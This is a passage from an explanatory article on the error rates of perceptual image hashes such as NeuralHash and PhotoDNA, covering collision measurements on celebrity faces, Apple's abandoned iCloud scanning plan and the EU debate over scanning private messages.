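The rule does fit some cases reasonably well. A person who wants to get a known image past a filter has to start from that image and keep its content recognisable. Even then, the change doesn't have to be invisible, and the changes that evaded perceptual hashes in the attacks described earlier were often easy to see.

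Defenders of small-norm research can reply that it also shows what networks rely on. If a change leaves a picture looking the same to a person but changes the label, the network has relied on something its designers did not intend, whether or not an attacker would ever exploit it. The experiments with relabelled images, in which networks learned to classify real photographs from patterns that people cannot see, are hard to explain otherwise. A small limit on the norm is useful here because it avoids disputes about whether the correct label has changed.

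This reply is sound within its scope, but it changes what a good score means. Robust accuracy at 8/255 tests what a network has learned on only one narrow family of changes, and the losses in fog and low contrast show that improving it can make other things worse. Ford and colleagues recommend also reporting results on everyday image damage, which takes little extra work. Robust accuracy is a weak predictor of how a product will fare against real attackers unless someone can say why those attackers would stay within the limit.

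## Error rates of perceptual hashes on unmodified images and in use

A perceptual hash can match unrelated photographs or miss copies even without an attack, and operators have published little about how often either happens. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel made the most detailed independent measurement, testing NeuralHash and PhotoDNA on several sets of about 200,000 images.

### Matches among celebrity faces

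Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to illegal images, so they used CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They computed a code for every photograph and looked for pairs with matching codes. They then inspected these pairs and counted a match as correct if the two pictures looked the same or the case was doubtful, and as a natural collision if the pictures were clearly different.

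They repeated the NeuralHash test on blurred versions of the same faces, because offenders may blur faces to hide who is in a picture. They also ran both hashes on an equally large set of photographs without people.

For NeuralHash they counted only identical codes as matches. For PhotoDNA they used the L2 distance between codes, with match thresholds of 150 and 175. Microsoft has not disclosed which distance or threshold it uses, but Martin Steinebach recommended this range in a 2023 analysis. The PhotoDNA threshold of 1,800 in the attack experiments is on a different scale because it applies to the plain sum of the differences.

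| Hash and matching rule | Images | Natural collisions | Look-alikes missed | Equivalent hash length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical codes | Unaltered faces | 12 | 64.7% | 30.7 bits |
| NeuralHash, identical codes | Lightly blurred | 12 | 65.9% | 30.6 bits |
| NeuralHash, identical codes | Only the face blurred | 6 | 77.3% | 31.9 bits |
| NeuralHash, identical codes | Moderately blurred | 126 | 57.9% | 27.2 bits |
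| NeuralHash, identical codes | Heavily blurred | 270 | 47.3% | 26.0 bits |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | Unaltered faces | 1 | 24.1% | 34.2 bits |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | Unaltered faces | 32 | 17.8% | 29.2 bits |

Neither hash produced a natural collision among the photographs without people.

The miss rates are based on at least 4,629 photographs in CelebA that look the same as another one. NeuralHash matched 1,559 of them, which gives a miss rate of 66.3% by the paper's formula. The figure in the paper's table is 64.7%, but the difference is too small to matter.

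Steinebach found no false matches for PhotoDNA below a distance of 200, and a detection rate above 99% at the recommended thresholds. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found their first collision at a distance of 144. Raising the threshold from 150 to 175 caught 294 more look-alikes but added 31 collisions.

### The birthday calculation

In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly above one half, because the group contains 253 pairs. Hash collisions also depend on the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of images. If 96-bit hashes were evenly spread, two images would have the same hash with probability $2^{-96}$, and the first collision should come after about $2^{48}$ images, or 280 trillion. With the unaltered faces, it came after about 70,000 images.

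Part of the reason is that some bits of NeuralHash are lopsided for faces. If the $i$th bit is 1 with probability $p_i$, and the bits are independent, two codes agree with probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{96} \left(p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2\right).$$

Two randomly chosen images agree on a hash bit 50% of the time if the bit is 1 for half of all images, and 68% of the time if it is 1 for 80% of them. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured how often each bit is 1 in photographs without people, faces, and heavily blurred faces, using 30,000 images of each. For photographs without people, every bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and for heavily blurred faces, 61 did.

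Unbalanced bits explain only a little of the result. With the measured probabilities for unaltered faces, the formula still gives a first collision at about $2^{43.5}$ images, or 12 trillion. Most of the shortfall must come from bits that change together. Two independent, balanced bits have the same value half the time. Among faces, 14% of pairs of bits had the same value less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% for photographs without people. Portraits share a layout, with an oval of skin near the middle and hair around it, which probably fixes many bits at once.

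To summarise all this in one number, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ask how long an ideal hash, with balanced and independent bits, would have to be to collide as often as the real one. If $q$ of $N$ images share a code with an unrelated image, this equivalent hash length is approximately

$$n' \approx \log_2 \frac{N(N-1)}{q} .$$

The 12 NeuralHash collisions involved 24 photographs, so $q = 24$ and $n'$ is 30.7 bits. On faces, the 96-bit hash therefore collides as often as an ideal hash of about 31 bits, or once in every 1.7 billion pairs.

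If a service's list has one million codes, and both an upload and the listed images resemble the CelebA faces, the chance of a false match for that upload is

$$\frac{10^6}{2^{30.7}} \approx 0.057\% .$$

The paper's highest false-positive rates come from comparing every image in a set with every other. In a set of 100 million faces, the paper estimates that 5.5% of unaltered images would collide under NeuralHash, and 77.5% of heavily blurred ones. A service that scans 100 million uploads against a list of one million would wrongly match about 0.057% of them. Root.cz's *Chat Control*, a Czech news report, says the research found up to 10% of images wrongly flagged, but does not mention that rates this high depend on the number of hashes compared.

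### Limits of the face test

CelebA consists mostly of frontal portraits, and over 70% of the people in it are white. Images of abuse probably vary more in pose and background, which would make collisions rarer. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that error rates on those images may be somewhat lower. They asked organisations that hold such images to allow a test, but none had agreed when they submitted the paper.

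The absence of collisions among about 20 billion pairs of photographs without people is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the true rate could still be as high as one in 7 billion pairs. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (August 2021) reported two natural NeuralHash collisions in ImageNet, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe theirs as the first. If the search covered the usual 1.3 million training photographs, the rate was about one in 400 billion pairs, hundreds of times lower than among faces. At that rate, a set of 200,000 images would probably contain none.

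The miss rates are harder to interpret because the look-alikes include more than copies. Some are identical files or the same photograph with a different filter, but others are separate photographs of someone in a very similar pose. A system built to find copies may reasonably give those separate photographs different codes. The paper doesn't report how many pairs were of each kind, so it doesn't show how often NeuralHash or PhotoDNA misses a true copy. The miss rates for the whole group could also be too low, because 4,629 is a minimum count and the researchers may have overlooked look-alikes that the hashes also missed.

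For NeuralHash, both columns of the table count only identical codes as matches. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Apple's documents indicate that its system also took near-matches into account. Counting near-matches would lower the 64.7% and raise the 12, but the paper does not measure by how much. The PhotoDNA results don't have this problem because they use a threshold throughout.

### "One in 50 billion"

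In a 2023 report to Parliament and the Council, the European Commission put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the number to written testimony that Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2019. Farid did not explain in the testimony how the number was obtained.

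The figure of one in 50 billion had appeared earlier as a design goal. In 2008 Microsoft, Farid and NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, agreed that a hash for finding known images of abuse should have a misclassification rate no higher than this and should recognise at least 99% of the images it was meant to find. A later test may have confirmed the misclassification rate, but no test has been made public that would let others check it.

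Whether the new measurements contradict the claim depends on what "one in 50 billion" counts. If it counts comparisons between two images, the results are compatible with the claim at a threshold of 150 but not at 175. At 150, PhotoDNA produced one collision in about 20 billion comparisons. A test of this size would find at least one collision about a third of the time if the true rate were one in 50 billion. At 175, PhotoDNA produced 32 collisions, while the expected number at that rate would be 0.4.

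The wording of the 2008 requirement suggests that the claimed rate of one in 50 billion instead applies to one image checked against the whole list. With a list of one million faces and a threshold of 150, the equivalent length of 34.2 bits implies a false match for about one face in 20,000, roughly 2.5 million times the claimed rate. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single collision, but even a rate a hundred times lower would be far above the claimed one.

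The two readings also require different amounts of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 50 billion, a tester needs about 150 billion trials without an error. On the first reading, about 550,000 unrelated images provide enough pairs. On the second, the tester would need 150 billion unrelated images, so it is hard to see how anyone could have established the claim by direct testing.

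### Apple's proposal

In August 2021 Apple announced that when users uploaded photographs to iCloud Photos, it would check them against a list of known illegal images. The user's device would compute each photograph's NeuralHash code, and the system would compare it with codes supplied by child-safety organisations. Apple could decrypt the matching photographs only after an account reached a set number of matches, which Apple engineers have said in public presentations was about 30. Staff would then look at the photographs before reporting anyone.

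Apple stated that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. Such a low probability depends mostly on the threshold of 30 matches. If a user uploads 10,000 photographs of faces in a year, and each has a 0.057% chance of a false match, the expected number of false matches is about 5.7. If the matches are independent, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of reaching 30 is about one in a trillion.

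So for this user, a hash that collides far more often than its length suggests could still be compatible with Apple's claim. But the result is very sensitive to the assumptions. With 20,000 photographs instead of 10,000, the expected number doubles to 11.5, and the chance of reaching 30 rises to about four in a million.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation, because people take many pictures of the same child in the same room, often within seconds. If one of these matches a listed image, the others are more likely to match it too. In an extreme case, the 10,000 photographs come in 1,000 bursts of ten, and all ten pictures in a burst have the same code. The expected number of false matches is still 5.7, but three matching bursts are enough to reach 30, and the chance of three or more is about 2%.

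Real bursts would behave somewhat differently, because NeuralHash often gives different codes to pictures that look alike. This makes it worse at finding copies but also breaks up runs of false matches. The chance for such a user is therefore between one in a trillion and 2%, and a narrower estimate would require tests on whole photo libraries rather than collections of separate images. Apple's staff would review an account after it crossed the threshold, so even then the user would not automatically be reported.

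When the first forced collisions appeared later that month, Apple replied that the extracted copy of NeuralHash was not the final version, according to press reports collected by Tsai (2021). Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too, according to the same reports. Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022.

Around the end of 2023, Apple nevertheless updated the NeuralHash files on its devices, and it has not said what they are for. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel repeated their test on the newer version. Both versions produced 12 collisions among unaltered faces, but the newer one produced 90 instead of 6 when only the face was blurred, and more than 1,000 instead of 270 among heavily blurred images.

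Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel sent their findings to Apple and Microsoft. Apple reproduced all the results, acknowledged the problems and said it was investigating solutions. It responded more openly than in 2021, although it no longer had a scanning plan to defend. The researchers describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive and say their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use.

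### Operators' figures, review and appeals

Companies that scan images know how often their systems wrongly flag an image, at least for the errors that someone notices. Meta reported a false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024, and similarly low rates for the previous two years. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider these rates consistent with their own estimates for PhotoDNA, which include 0.16% for a million images at a threshold of 175.

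The resemblance is probably a coincidence. A rate "after appeals" most naturally means a share of the items Meta acted on, while the 0.16% is a share of all the images compared. Suppose a platform scans a billion images and flags 100,000, of which 120 are harmless. Its error rate is 0.12% of flagged images but only about one in 8 million scanned images. If the same platform had carried 1,000 illegal images, the same 120 mistakes would be more than 10% of what it flagged. The error rate among flagged images therefore depends on how much illegal material people share, as well as on the hash.

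Appeals also reveal only the errors that people contest. Someone who has lost an account may not know why, or may not want to dispute such an accusation. The reported figure is then too low, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Reports to NCMEC are an even less direct measure. The European digital-rights group EDRi (2023) says that they contain many false positives, such as pictures of naked children on a beach or images that teenagers voluntarily sent each other. These errors mostly don't show how often unrelated pictures have matching codes, because they can arise in other ways. A hash may correctly find a copy of a picture that should never have been listed, or a separate program that looks for *new* abuse images may misjudge a family photograph. EDRi also points out that the totals depend on which companies choose to scan, and that Meta sent 85% of the reports in 2022.

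Human review can catch both natural and forced collisions, but it requires a stranger to see a private photograph. The user can appeal only after the review, and may meanwhile have lost access to an account and everything stored in it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that such procedures can take considerable time.

They conclude that PhotoDNA's false matches seem manageable at current thresholds, but only because companies accept more missed copies and rely heavily on reviewers and appeals. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, though the thresholds are secret and the rate of missed copies is unknown.

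### Scanning private messages in the European Union

These error rates have become part of a political dispute. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order messaging services to scan for known and new images of abuse and for attempts to groom children. In October 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, proposed dropping these mandatory orders. Mondaq's *Chat Control* lists among the reasons doubts about the reliability of the available technology and concerns about fundamental rights and cybersecurity.

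A separate, temporary law lets services voluntarily scan unencrypted messages. It lapsed in April 2026 and returned in July, although more members of Parliament had voted against it than for it. It now runs until 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). The negotiators are now arguing about what should replace it.

Parliament wants to limit scanning to suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. The Council's November 2025 position would let services scan voluntarily, and the Irish presidency has proposed making a version of the temporary rules permanent. According to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, a report by the German outlet netzpolitik.org, the Council does not want the number of images found to fall below the current level. The report also describes a proposal for "search plans", in which a service would apparently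 have to name its detection technology and its safeguards against errors. In late September, Parliament and the Council failed to agree on private messages.

By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists and other experts from 34 countries had signed an open letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). They say that all widely deployed perceptual hashes are considerably less precise and secure than their makers originally claimed, and that they know of no viable alternative. (The certified hashes described earlier don't resolve this objection, because their proofs cover small changes, not chance matches between unaltered photographs.) They also say that no one can currently build a reliable system for detecting new images or grooming with error rates below a few percent.

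The letter does not independently confirm the study by Preneel and Leblanc-Albarel, because both signed it and its only named example of recent research on known images is work on PhotoDNA. Its warning about false accusations against hundreds of thousands of users concerns attacks that deliberately force collisions, not the natural collisions measured on faces. The statement about new images matters more for the number of errors. At an error rate of 1%, a service that scanned a billion harmless pictures would flag ten million of them. By the face estimate, PhotoDNA with a threshold of 150 and a list of one million would flag about 50,000, and fewer if many of the pictures showed no people.

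The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that assesses abuse images and works to stop their spread, takes a very different view. Sexton (2026), the foundation's chief technology officer, set out its case in June in *Separating fact from fiction*, before the December letter but in response to similar criticism. Sexton argues that companies have used hash matching for many years, that moderators alone cannot cope with the volume of material, and that several imperfect safeguards can cover each other's gaps. Sexton also calls for human oversight and robust redress for people who are wrongly flagged.

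The argument about layers is reasonable, and Apple's proposal was supposed to work that way. But the article gives no error rates. Its claim that matching signatures mean matching files is true of MD5 and SHA-256, its examples of hashing, but not of perceptual hashes. Long use shows that PhotoDNA finds a great deal of illegal material, but not how many copies it misses or how many harmless pictures reviewers have to open.

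Limiting scans to suspects would greatly reduce the number of innocent pictures checked, although it would not make any hash more accurate. If a service scanned only 1,000 accounts with 10,000 face photographs each, the same PhotoDNA estimate implies about 500 false matches, compared with 50,000 for a billion pictures. However, the service would find nothing in the accounts of people whom nobody suspects. Hannah Swirsky, the foundation's head of policy, told TechRadar in July that such a limit would be a mistake given the scale of the problem.

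The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026, with the next, and possibly final, round of political talks due on 8 December, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. The article also describes a leaked document in which Germany, France and Spain favour letting services scan for unknown images and grooming, the tasks with the highest error rates. The signatories add that it is unclear whether the latest proposal could extend scanning to encrypted services. Scanning those services would require putting the detection software on users' devices, where attackers could extract and study it, as with NeuralHash.
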